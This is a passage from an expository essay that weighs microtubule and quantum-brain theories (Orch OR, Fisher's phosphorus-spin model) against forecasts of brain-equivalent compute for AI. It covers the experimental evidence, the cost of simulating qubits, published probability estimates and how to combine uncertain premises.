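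The single-celled organism *Euplotes* provides better evidence that microtubules can help control behaviour. It walks on leg-like bundles of hairs, and microtubule fibres inside the cell connect these legs. According to Echternach, researchers found that *Euplotes* could no longer coordinate its steps after they gave it a drug that breaks down microtubules, and that paclitaxel improved its coordination. The researchers describe the network of fibres as a simple computer that switches between patterns of movement. But the fibres could do this by pulling on each other, and the steps are too slow to require the millions of changes per second that Hameroff assumes for each tubulin.

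### How supporters and critics interpret the evidence

To explain these findings together, Wiest proposes that entangled microtubules in many neurons form a delicate quantum state, which is consciousness itself. Anaesthetic molecules bind to many proteins, but in his account the binding affects consciousness only where it disturbs that state. This would explain how such weak, unselective binding can remove consciousness and leave much else intact. He rejects the alternative that microtubules affect consciousness by carrying supplies to synapses, because the known ways isoflurane reduces signalling at synapses don't seem to involve microtubules.

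The explanation is coherent, but the experiments support its parts separately and mostly under different conditions. Babcock and colleagues saw brighter fluorescence but did not test anaesthetics. Kalra and colleagues tested anaesthetics on a process that they doubt living things use. The rat study used living animals but did not measure any quantum effect. Wiest's objection to the classical account also applies to his own, since nobody has shown that isoflurane acts on consciousness through a quantum state of microtubules.

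Supporters disagree about what the experiments confirm. Khan and colleagues say that Orch OR has more experimental support than the classical theories of consciousness. Roeloffs and Tuszynski accept quantum states in microtubules but think a lack of experimental support has cast doubt on gravitational collapse, which is half of the theory. In their version, the brain's self-monitoring switches microtubules between quantum and classical operation, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested this mechanism as a whole. They also cite simulations by Babcock's group as evidence that quantum effects grow more robust in larger networks. Those simulations show that superradiance in a larger network can withstand more variation between tryptophans, but not that a larger superposition survives longer in salt water.

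Ma and Wang reviewed three groups of quantum theories and concluded that none yet meets their standards for physical plausibility, explanation of experience and testability. They rate the microtubule theories as the most developed, but say that most of the evidence comes from outside living brains. Orch OR requires quantum effects to extend across thousands of neurons, while *What is quantum biology?* (2026) describes it as an open question whether quantum effects that matter to living things extend beyond a few nanometres.

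### Proposed tests

The most direct test of Wiest's explanation would be to see whether anaesthetics weaken superradiance. Echternach proposes repeating the fluorescence experiment with isoflurane, propofol and xenon, and specifies in advance which results would count against the idea. Ma and Wang want researchers to try many anaesthetics at several concentrations. If the theory is right, a larger dose should weaken the quantum signal more, and a more potent drug should weaken it at a lower concentration.

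No published experiment has done this. In October 2026, Echternach still described the test as future work, and Ma and Wang found that the predicted match with potency had appeared only in computer models. Kalra and colleagues came closest, but they tested two anaesthetics at one concentration and did not measure superradiance.

Anaesthetic gases might dim the fluorescence of tubulin in order of potency even if tubulin has nothing to do with consciousness. Their potency closely follows how well they dissolve in oil, so more potent gases will tend to collect in the oily parts of almost any protein. A better test would include substances that dissolve well in oil but don't cause anaesthesia, and drugs such as picrotoxin that excite the brain. It would also compare tubulin with proteins that play no part in the theory.

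Other proposed experiments would fill specific gaps:

- Measuring how long the fluorescence lasts would show whether microtubules really emit light faster than single tryptophans. Babcock and colleagues warn that this is difficult, because it requires measurements from femtoseconds to nanoseconds and the fluorescence doesn't fade at a single steady rate.
- The laser-pulse experiment that Echternach proposes would measure directly how long a superposition lasts.
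- Khan and colleagues suggest shining light on the brains of living animals to look for a signal from microtubules that shifts or weakens when the animals lose consciousness.
- Ma and Wang call for larger animal studies in several laboratories, with the methods and predictions published beforehand. For epothilone, random assignment of animals to drug and control groups on the same schedule would remove the problem of tolerance.

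### What no experiment has shown

Nobody has observed a microtubule performing a quantum operation on information. Engineers demonstrate such an operation by putting a qubit in a known state, changing it in a controlled way and measuring it, then repeating the procedure until the results show interference. To do the same with tubulin, researchers would need to identify two states, find a way to set them and detect interference between them. In the light experiments, researchers added energy and measured how much came out or how far it moved. Nothing in those experiments represented an input, and no part of a cell used the output.

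Nobody has shown that an animal's behaviour depends on such an operation either. To show this, an experimenter would have to disturb the quantum process without also changing the cell's transport, structure or ion channels. Epothilone can't do this, because it mainly affects the microtubule's structure. Replacing atoms in tubulin with isotopes that have a different nuclear spin might come closer, but it would test only versions of the theory in which nuclear spin matters.

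The classical version of the claim lacks the same evidence. No one has recorded a single tubulin in a living neuron switching as fast as Tuszynski and Hameroff assume, or shown that a different pattern of switching would have changed the timing of the neuron's firing.

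## What each theory would imply for the compute an AI needs

Even if future experiments showed that microtubules affect how people think, an AI forecaster wouldn't know how to adjust estimates of brain compute. "The microtubule view" can mean at least four hypotheses with very different implications for those estimates, and only one leads directly to a figure such as 10^28.

| Hypothesis | What it implies for brain compute | Who holds it |
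|---|---|---|
| Fast classical processing: tubulins switch like very fast bits | A finite figure, about 10^26 to 10^28 operations per second | Tuszynski in his 2006 talk; Hameroff when he argues against AI forecasts |
| Quantum computation: microtubules hold qubits that obey standard quantum mechanics | A number of qubits, with no fixed equivalent in FLOP/s | Tuszynski in his work on quantum states |
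| Non-computable collapse: qubits collapse in a way that no program can reproduce | No figure, because no digital computer would be enough | Penrose; Hameroff in Orch OR |
| Consciousness without capability: quantum events produce experience but don't change what the brain can do | Nothing beyond the ordinary estimate | None of the three |

Hameroff appears twice in the table because his tubulin count is an argument about speed, while Orch OR is a claim about what computers can do at any speed. Tuszynski has also worked on both classical and quantum processing, but the table doesn't list him under collapse because he has expressed doubt about it in recent work.

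### Counting qubits

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what emulating a brain would require if its microtubules perform quantum computation. They assume 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons that fill one thirtieth of the brain. These figures give 10^16 microtubules. If each stores one qubit and all of them share a single quantum state, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^16) bits, which is physically impossible. If the quantum states stay inside individual cells, the emulation would need 10^11 connected quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each.

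Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs give about 4×10^11 microtubules for a 1.4-litre brain, or four per neuron, rather than 10^16. They seem to have multiplied the density of microtubules by the volume of the whole brain, which gives their total length in micrometres instead of their number. Four per neuron is probably too few, since Tuszynski assumed 10,000. One qubit per microtubule is also a guess. Early versions of Orch OR treated each tubulin as a qubit, which would make 10^9 qubits per neuron. According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, the newer version uses helical paths along the tube instead.

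A mistake of this size would change a classical estimate by four or five powers of ten, but it matters far more here because the number of qubits is an exponent. Three qubits have eight possible patterns of 0s and 1s, from 000 to 111, and every extra qubit doubles the number of patterns. A general quantum state gives each pattern its own amplitude, a number that determines how likely a measurement is to find that pattern and how the pattern interferes with the others. A computer can't save space by describing the qubits one at a time, because entangled qubits don't have separate states. Operating on one qubit can also change every amplitude, so the computation grows as fast as the memory.

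*Benchmarking Supercomputers with the Jülich Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* (2019) puts the memory for a full simulation of N qubits at slightly more than 2^(N+4) bytes, or 16 bytes per amplitude. A laptop can simulate about 30 qubits. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) reports simulating 50 qubits on the JUPITER supercomputer. According to SciTechDaily, 50 qubits take about 2 petabytes of memory, which is only about 2 bytes per amplitude.

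The table below shows the results of this method for several versions of a quantum brain, assuming that each qubit changes 10^7 times per second (the rate Hameroff uses for tubulin) and that each change takes 14 FLOP per amplitude.

| Qubits in the brain | Qubits entangled together | FLOP/s for a full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10^11 (Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs, corrected) | 4, within one neuron | 10^21 |
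| 10^16 | 10 | 10^27 |
| 60 | 60 | 10^28 |
| 1.3×10^16 | 130,000, within one neuron | more than 10^39,000 |
| 10^16 | all of them | about 10^(3×10^15) |

Tuszynski's 10^28 operations per second would therefore be enough to simulate only 60 entangled qubits. Simulating 109 would take 10^43 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating every molecule in the brain. The compute needed depends much less on the total number of qubits than on how many are entangled together. If decoherence broke the entanglement into small groups, simulating a quantum brain would take a finite and perhaps ordinary number of FLOP/s. Better programs can also reduce the compute when the entanglement is weak.

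A quantum computer avoids the exponential growth in compute because its own qubits can represent the brain's, with extra ones to correct errors. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation would still be possible with the right machine. Copying a particular person would be harder because, as Aaronson explained in his debate with Penrose, quantum mechanics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state while keeping the original. But an AI only has to do what brains do, so it doesn't need a copy of anyone's quantum state.

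### Where quantum computers are faster

An AI would need enough compute to simulate the brain's qubits only if the qubits gave the brain abilities that ordinary computers can't match with less compute. Quantum computers have an advantage on fewer problems than one might expect from the exponential growth in the number of amplitudes. A state of 60 qubits has about 10^18 amplitudes, but measuring it gives only one pattern of 60 bits, chosen at random. A quantum program has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel so that a measurement will probably find the right one.

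This works very well for factoring large numbers, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern and interference can reveal how often it repeats. In 1994 Peter Shor used this to design a quantum method that is vastly faster than any known ordinary one. A search through unrelated possibilities, such as the combinations of a lock, has no such pattern. The best quantum method for that kind of search, Grover's algorithm, takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possibilities. For a lock with a trillion combinations, that is about a million steps, so the speedup is useful but not exponential.

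In *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (2008), Aaronson expects quantum computers to be exceptionally fast at a few tasks and only modestly better at most others. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), he asked whether any physical process could efficiently solve NP-complete problems, a class that includes many scheduling and route-planning puzzles. He considered soap bubbles, protein folding, quantum computing and other methods, and didn't believe any would work. At the time, nobody had proved that quantum computers couldn't solve these problems efficiently. Nobody had even proved that the problems were hard for ordinary computers, as he acknowledged in *A complexity theorist's (non)apology*.

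If the brain were a powerful quantum computer, people might be surprisingly good at the tasks that quantum computers do well. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) found no evidence that brains can factor large numbers quickly or do anything similar. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's summary, *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (Koch and Hepp, 2006) argues that neurons already have plenty of classical ways to compute, and that nothing the brain does seems to need any other kind.

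This evidence isn't conclusive, because quantum computation might have evolved for vision or memory, where people can't use it to do arithmetic. Even then it might not help much, since a quantum method can be faster for enormous problems and still be slower for the ones an animal meets. Litt and colleagues compare a method that takes 9,000 × n^7 steps for a problem of size n with one that takes 2^n. The exponential method is much slower for large problems, but it is faster for every size from 2 to 53.

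Hameroff replied to Litt and colleagues in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, arguing that Orch OR is compatible with ordinary computation by neurons and questioning whether neurons alone could account for the brain's synchronised rhythms. Those rhythms might need a better explanation, but they would not be hard for a classical computer to produce. Complexity in general is not evidence of quantum computation either, since the weather is also very complex and nobody concludes that it performs quantum computation. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (Wendin, 2019) describes a widespread view that the brain is too complex for ordinary computers to simulate efficiently, which has led people to ask whether quantum effects are responsible.

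### Why Orch OR has no place on the chart

In Orch OR, quantum computation only prepares for the collapse. According to Gassab and colleagues, the theory's basic assumption is that consciousness arises from a sequence of events "beyond the scope of any computable process". If those events guide what people do, no amount of computing speed can reproduce the brain's behaviour. Placing Orch OR at 10^28 FLOP/s on a chart of brain compute estimates is therefore a category error, and any other figure would be equally wrong.

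The mistake is easy to make, because Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 review presents their classical count of tubulin switches alongside the theory of collapse. A forecaster who takes Orch OR seriously should treat its probability as the chance that no digital computer is enough, and keep it separate from the distribution over FLOP/s. A machine that used the same physics as the brain might still work, but nobody could express its capacity in FLOP/s.

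Orch OR belongs in this separate category only if collapses follow the non-computable rule that Penrose expects but hasn't found. If their outcomes are random instead, the theory describes ordinary quantum computation.

Some people have looked for non-computable abilities in analog processing instead. In theory, a system that stored quantities with unlimited precision could compute things that no program can. Sandberg and Bostrom think noise prevents this in the brain. In recordings of the brain's electric fields, for example, firing neurons typically cause fluctuations of about a millivolt, against background noise of tens of microvolts. Six or seven bits are enough to describe such a signal at any moment, and further bits would mostly record noise.

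### Consciousness and capability

Brain compute measures the computation needed to perform tasks. If quantum events in microtubules produce experience but don't affect behaviour, an AI can perform just as well without simulating them, though it might not be conscious.

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation good enough to produce the experiences of a mind. A person who hopes to survive as a computer program needs a mind emulation, so it matters to them whether consciousness requires collapsing qubits, but it doesn't matter for forecasting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

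In Orch OR as Penrose and Hameroff describe it, the collapse is supposed to influence when neurons fire, so it is not a theory of this kind. But that influence might be too small to affect performance. Litt and colleagues cite evidence that spike times measured to within about a millisecond capture nearly all the information spikes carry. A collapse that moved a spike by a microsecond would make no difference in most of the brain, although parts of a barn owl's auditory system are that precise.

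The idea that consciousness has no effect on behaviour is awkward because talking about being conscious is itself behaviour. If quantum events produce experience without changing anything people do, they had no influence on what Penrose and Hameroff wrote about them.

Extra capability wouldn't explain consciousness either. Aaronson says that a device that could tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no computer can do, would seem just as robotic as an ordinary computer. So we would learn little about experience from evidence that the brain has an unusual ability. A successful theory of experience might also have no bearing on how much compute an AI needs.

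### A quantum brain without microtubules

Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has proposed a quantum theory of the brain that doesn't involve microtubules. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), he began with the problem of decoherence and looked for something in the body that could avoid it. He chose the nuclear spin of phosphorus. Nuclear spins interact very weakly with their surroundings, and phosphorus and hydrogen are the only common elements in the body whose nuclei have the type of spin that electric fields don't disturb. The theory works as follows:

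1. An enzyme splits a molecule called pyrophosphate into two phosphate ions, each with one phosphorus atom. Fisher argues that the reaction favours pairs whose spins are entangled.
2. The phosphates combine with calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters that contain six phosphorus atoms. The calcium and oxygen around them have no nuclear spin, so they don't disturb the phosphorus. Fisher estimates that the spins stay coherent for about a day.
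3. Neurons take in Posner molecules at their synapses.
4. Two of the molecules can bind inside a neuron, with a probability that depends on their spins. The pair then breaks up and releases 18 calcium ions, which make the synapse release more of its signalling chemical.
5. If those molecules are entangled with others in a second neuron, binding in one neuron changes the chance of binding in the other. The two neurons' firing becomes correlated.

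Fisher doesn't estimate how many operations per second this would amount to, and the theory doesn't imply a large number. His simplest example has four Posner molecules with 24 spins, few enough for a laptop to simulate in full. A program could also do a simpler calculation, because in his model whether two molecules bind depends on only one property of each, which has three possible values. His formula for the chance of each combination of reactions adds up at most 81 terms, which takes about 200 FLOP. If every synaptic signal in the brain involved one such calculation, the total would be between 2×10^15 and 2×10^17 FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's ordinary range. Correlations between distant neurons aren't a problem, since a computer that simulates both neurons can choose the two outcomes together.

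An AI would need much more compute if the brain used large clouds of entangled Posner molecules, a possibility Fisher also considers. In *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017), Yunger Halpern and Crosson assume that he is right and work out how well the spins could store, communicate and process information. No ordinary computer could fully simulate thousands of entangled spins, and the same would be true for microtubules.

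The theory has had mixed results. Adams and Petruccione (2025), in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, report that later calculations lowered the estimated coherence time to about half an hour, and that a more recent one gave less than a second for entanglement between separate molecules. That might still be long enough, since neurons send signals within milliseconds. A bigger problem is that the way spins affect binding depends on the molecule's symmetry, which real Posner molecules may not have.

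In the theory's favour, an older experiment found that two isotopes of lithium with different nuclear spins had different effects on how rats cared for their young. Recent work found that lithium isotopes also affect how calcium phosphate forms in solution. But an experiment with calcium isotopes found no difference, and nobody has yet shown that entangled phosphorus spins do anything in a living brain.

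### Whether an AI must work as the brain does

A correct theory of the brain sets a compute requirement for AI only if there is no way to do the same tasks with less compute. Litt and colleagues compare quantum explanations of thought to explaining how birds fly by describing the bonds between atoms in their feathers. The bonds help make the feathers stiff and strong, but a wing made of something else can have the same properties. Aircraft fly without feathers or flapping wings. Computers also became better than people at chess by playing differently, examining far more positions than any person could.

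These examples show that a machine can sometimes reach the same result by another route, but not that it always can. Penrose has the best reason to say that it can't, because he thinks understanding is beyond computation, whatever method the brain uses. If he is right, no program could reproduce understanding, so looking for one that needs less compute is pointless. A weaker version of this argument applies to quantum computation. If people could factor thousand-digit numbers in their heads, an AI on ordinary chips probably couldn't keep up, however good its software was. Both arguments depend on how hard the task is, and the brain's mechanism is only evidence of that difficulty.

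Evolution gives that clue some weight. Neurons use a lot of energy, and quantum states are hard to protect, so if the brain had evolved a way to keep and use them, they would presumably do something valuable that cells couldn't easily do otherwise. Litt and colleagues, however, argue that natural selection probably wouldn't have produced anything so complicated and fragile, since survival doesn't seem to require quantum computation. But their argument is a reason to doubt that the brain is a quantum computer, so it would matter less if experiments showed that the brain is one.

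A better reply is that evolution could select only from what cells can build. Cells can't make silicon chips that perform billions of operations per second, or copy what one brain has learned into another. The most efficient method for a cell may take a computer a lot of compute to imitate, and the computer may have other methods that need less.

The case that an AI would need to copy the brain is weakest for the theory of fast classical processing, because a classical computer can do anything that classical tubulins can do, probably without simulating every switch. Supporters of the other theories need an example of a task that people can do and ordinary computers can't. Penrose's example was mathematics, but computers that don't use quantum collapse have now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

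## How probable the highest estimates are

Published forecasts put the probability of a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s at only a few percent. None gives a separate probability for microtubule theories, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the evidence for each premise.

### Published probabilities

Carlsmith gives a probability of less than 10 percent that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. In an appendix, he considers a narrower case, a model that performs the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain. The table shows his probabilities for the minimum compute needed to run such a model.

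| FLOP/s | Probability | What would put the answer in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Less than one operation per synaptic signal is enough |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | Simple models of neurons and synapses are enough |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Learning and other complications need up to 100 times more |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Every synapse needs updating at least 1,000 times per second, or each neuron needs a large network to imitate it |
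| Above 10^21 | 5% | The experts and arguments behind the lower figures are wrong |

Any computer that can run this model can perform the brain's tasks, so by Carlsmith's figures the probability that the tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s is at most 5 percent. He describes the figures as rough and says they were still changing in the last stages of his work.

The 5 percent is mostly an allowance for error. Carlsmith saw little direct evidence that the brain requires so much compute, and some of the experts he consulted were very confident that such estimates were far too high. But those experts might share a mistaken picture of the brain. The brain might also rely on chemical or continuous electrical processes that are easy for a cell but take a lot of compute to simulate. He adds that when so much is unknown, a probability distribution should have long tails.

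He doesn't say how much of the 5 percent, if any, is for microtubules. In endnotes to the Open Philanthropy report, he says he left out classical signalling in microtubules partly because it doesn't seem prominent in discussions of the subject. He left out quantum computation for the similar reason that it plays a small part in mainstream neuroscience. He acknowledges that quantum effects may occur in living things despite the usual objections about warmth and noise, but he quotes Fisher, who in 2019 called his own phosphorus theory "a story at this stage".

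Cotra turned Carlsmith's work into a distribution over the size of a future AI system. She started from his median of about 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it tenfold, because she expected AI systems to be less efficient than the brain. She then spread probability over several powers of ten on either side of 10^16. To estimate the compute needed for training, she combined this distribution with several hypotheses about how much training such a system would need. She gave a 10 percent probability to all of these hypotheses being too low. Like Carlsmith's 5 percent, this figure covers any reason the requirement might be high.

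An older source of expert opinion is the May 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation study. They list 13 participants, from fields such as neuroscience, computing and nanotechnology. The study describes 11 levels of detail, from only high-level information processing, as in classic AI programs (level 1), to quantum interactions (level 11). In an informal poll, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that, at least until researchers understood the basics, parts of an emulation might need level 8 or 9, which cover protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report anyone choosing the quantum level.

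The poll supports low estimates less strongly than it might seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that level 4 takes 10^18 FLOP/s, level 5 takes 10^22 and level 6 takes 10^25. Tuszynski's figure lies between their estimates for levels 8 and 9, which are 10^27 and 10^30. Many participants therefore seem to have expected emulation to take more than 10^21 FLOP/s without believing that microtubules compute. They were also answering a question about copying a brain's workings, which may take far more compute than matching its performance. People who doubt that a computer can reproduce a brain at all had little reason to attend.

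Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the necessary level of detail as one of several unknowns, which also included funding, brain scanning and progress in neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the result, and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg found a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Emulation tended to arrive early in runs where a less detailed model was enough, while computing power was more often the obstacle in runs where it arrived late. Because the forecast assumes that emulation is feasible, it gives no probability that Penrose is right about non-computable physics.

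### Multiplying the premises

Of the four hypotheses that people call the microtubule view, only fast classical processing leads to a figure like 10^28 FLOP/s. It depends on four premises. The probability that all of them are true is the product of four numbers, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

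If each of these has a probability of 10 percent, the product is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the table compares it with a less even set of probabilities that fits the evidence better.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Even | Uneven | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microtubules process information in neurons | 10% | 30% | Cell biology, neuroscience |
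| They do so through about 10^28 changes per second | 10% | 1% | Biophysics, physics of computation |
| What people can do depends on those changes | 10% | 50% | Neuroscience |
| An AI can't do the same tasks with far less compute | 10% | 5% | Computer science |
| All four | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,000 | |

The first premise gets a probability as high as 30 percent because it is easy to satisfy. It would be true if microtubules stored some memories, as Hameroff suggests, even if their states changed slowly.

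The second is much less likely, because the brain has far too little energy for so many changes unless microtubules erase almost no information when they compute.

But if cells had evolved a way to do that, they would probably use it for something important, so the third premise gets a probability of 50 percent. The fourth gets a low probability because a classical computer can probably produce the same results without tracking every switch.

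Both sets of numbers are guesses, and small changes to all four numbers in a set make a large difference to the result. For example, in the set where all four are equal, doubling each from 10 to 20 percent raises the result sixteenfold, to 1 in 625.

### Premises that depend on each other

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination, though that doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown unexpected strength, so his chances at the fourth should go up. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split a claim into steps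 tend to judge each step by what they believe now, when they should judge it by what they would believe if the earlier steps were true.

The same thing could happen with microtubules. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that neuroscience is badly wrong about what happens inside neurons. If it is, each of the four premises has a 50 percent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 5 percent chance. The overall probability of each premise is then 9.5 percent. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives about 1 in 12,000, but the correct probability that all four are true is about 1 in 160. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which neuroscience is badly wrong, where the premises tend to be true together.

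A 10 percent chance of so large a mistake is generous. With 1 percent, the probability is about 1 in 1,600. Even that is probably too high, because that figure uses a 50 percent chance for each of the second and fourth premises if neuroscience is wrong. A revolution in neuroscience would not change either premise very much, since the energy needed to erase a bit is a matter of physics, and whether an AI can find a more efficient method is a question for computer science.

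Splitting a claim into steps can also produce whatever answer one wants. Anyone who divided the same hypothesis into eight steps and gave each 10 percent would get 1 in 100 million. But people who don't split a claim often overestimate its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that many people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, which it can't be. The story of microtubules as tiny computers is detailed and vivid, so it helps to count the separate things that have to be true.

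### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about the risk of physics experiments causing a catastrophe. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, most of the risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong. One of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

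For a hypothesis H, the full probability is:

P(H) = P(argument sound) × P(H, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(H, if flawed)

Suppose that the estimate of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of resting on flawed reasoning. The second half of the formula then sets a floor under the total, which depends on how likely the hypothesis would be if the reasoning were flawed:

- If it would then be certain, the total is about 1 in 100.
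- If it would have a 10 percent chance, the total is about 1 in 900.
- If it would have a 1 percent chance, the total is about 1 in 5,000.

The first case is unrealistic, because finding a mistake in an argument against a hypothesis doesn't make the hypothesis true. But in either of the other cases, it would be hard to justify a probability as low as one in a million, however small the product of the premises' probabilities is.

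Is 1 percent a fair allowance for flawed reasoning? Supporters and critics of the theories have both made arithmetic mistakes, some by a factor of 1,000 or more. But few of these mistakes affect the main conclusions, and they don't all favour the same side.

Researchers can be wrong about basic facts about the brain for a long time. Carlsmith points out that they widely accepted a ratio of ten glial cells (which support neurons) to every neuron, until better counts showed it was about one to one. This is a reason to doubt any precise estimate, but the error was a factor of ten. The top of Carlsmith's ordinary range would have to be too low by a factor of 10^11 for Tuszynski's figure to be right.

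A single mistake is also less likely to matter because several of the arguments are independent. The energy argument, for example, doesn't depend on how strongly tubulin's tails repel each other or on whether an AI needs to copy the brain. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent.

### Who gets the probability in the floor

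An allowance for unknown mistakes belongs to every possible cause of a high requirement. If the usual estimates of brain compute are far too low, microtubules are only one of many possible reasons. Carlsmith lists several others:

- Branches of a neuron might do complicated processing before their signals reach the cell body. One group needed a very large artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, and a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take 10^21 FLOP/s.
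- The molecules at a synapse might carry out a learning method that takes far more than 100 operations per signal.
- Glial cells, or chemicals that spread through the brain outside synapses, might do more processing than researchers think.
- Much of the brain might depend on timing as precise as that of the barn owl's hearing.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent probability that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s because of something the usual arguments miss. If microtubules account for one-twentieth of that probability, their share is 1 in 2,000. Giving them the whole 1 percent would leave nothing for the other possible causes, some of which have better evidence.

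A long list of possible causes doesn't necessarily make a high requirement likely, though. Carlsmith notes that if the brain does very complex processing at its synapses, it probably does so in neurons' branches too, so these possibilities tend to be true or false together. The usual estimates could also be too high. For example, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be summarised with about ten numbers, so a model might not need to treat each neuron separately.

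### Whose judgement counts

Many people take Orch OR seriously because Penrose won a share of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes. But a claim about microtubules and AI draws on several fields, and nobody is an expert in all of them. The 2014 review by Hameroff and Penrose lists Penrose as a mathematician at Oxford and Hameroff as a member of the anaesthesiology and psychology departments at the University of Arizona. Penrose's knowledge of gravity is relevant to the collapse of superpositions, which plays no part in the estimate of 10^28. Hameroff's expertise in what anaesthetics do to patients doesn't establish how fast a tubulin switches or whether the switching computes anything. Tuszynski's work on the physics of microtubules is closer to the second premise, but none of the three has special authority on how much compute an AI needs.

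Many of the critics are also writing outside their own fields. Tegmark, for example, was best known as a cosmologist. His calculation has been influential because other people could check its steps and argue about its inputs, and did. Asking the right specialist about each step is the best way to judge work that crosses several fields.

No published survey appears to have asked neuroscientists or physicists how likely it is that the brain computes with microtubules, though some have asked related questions. In 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked other philosophers about theories of consciousness and, separately, about interpretations of quantum mechanics, but none of the answer options connected the two. In 2025, the journal Nature asked more than 1,000 physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred. Few chose theories in which superpositions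 collapse by themselves, as Penrose proposes. This is some evidence of what physicists think of his account of collapse, but not of whether tubulins act as fast classical bits.

Without a survey, the evidence for a consensus comes from journalists and individual scientists. The Atlantic (2016) reported that few researchers find quantum theories of the brain plausible, and quoted the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who said that one might as well explain thought with "pixie dust in the synapses". John Preskill, a Caltech physicist who specialises in quantum information, also wrote in Quantum Frontiers' *Wouldn’t you like to know what’s going on in my mind?* (2015) that scientists routinely dismiss the idea. He thought Fisher might be on to something, but admitted that neither of them knew whether the brain processes quantum information. Preskill's reaction suggests that at least some experts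 will reconsider when someone proposes a specific way around decoherence.

The experts Carlsmith consulted aren't a representative sample. He spoke to more than 30 people, some on other experts' recommendation, and thinks the way he found them may have favoured people with lower estimates. The names he lists don't include Hameroff, Penrose, Tuszynski or Fisher.

They also disagreed about how much is known. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubted that the list of the brain's parts still has major gaps, given how much the brain has been studied. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, thought nobody could yet put a limit on how much biological detail matters. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, thought the evidence was too weak to justify any conclusion about FLOP/s. So mainstream scientists can be very uncertain about the upper tail without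 believing in microtubule computing.

### The majority's record

A majority of scientists has sometimes wrongly rejected an idea. Most geologists dismissed continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, partly because he couldn't explain what moved the continents. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. Neuroscientists who have never studied computation in tubulin may likewise be rejecting it out of habit. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own trust in the field may rest on outdated assumptions and the limits of its instruments.

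But these stories are famous because the outsiders turned out to be right. In the 1960s, some chemists thought they had found a new form of water, but it was ordinary water with impurities. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed. A fair record would count every rejected idea, including the many forgotten ones, and no one has made such a count.

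Scientists accepted continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers after other researchers found evidence they could check for themselves. Geologists measured magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and doctors cured patients with antibiotics. Hameroff has described microtubules as computers since the 1980s, but the most important experimental claims, about electrical resonances, still need confirmation from other laboratories. This lack of confirmation is a reason to give the majority's view more weight here than its general record would suggest, though new measurements could change this.

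The figure of 10^28 FLOP/s may be wrong even if the majority is also wrong about microtubules. Wegener was right that continents move, but he greatly overestimated how fast Greenland was moving away from Europe. Hameroff could similarly be right that microtubules process information and wrong about how much. A probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 that an AI needs about 10^28 FLOP/s because of microtubules allows for linked premises, mistaken reasoning and a mistaken majority. A probability of 1 in 100 would require much better evidence for the switching rate, and some reason to think that computers can't do the same work with less computation.

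## What a small probability does to a forecast

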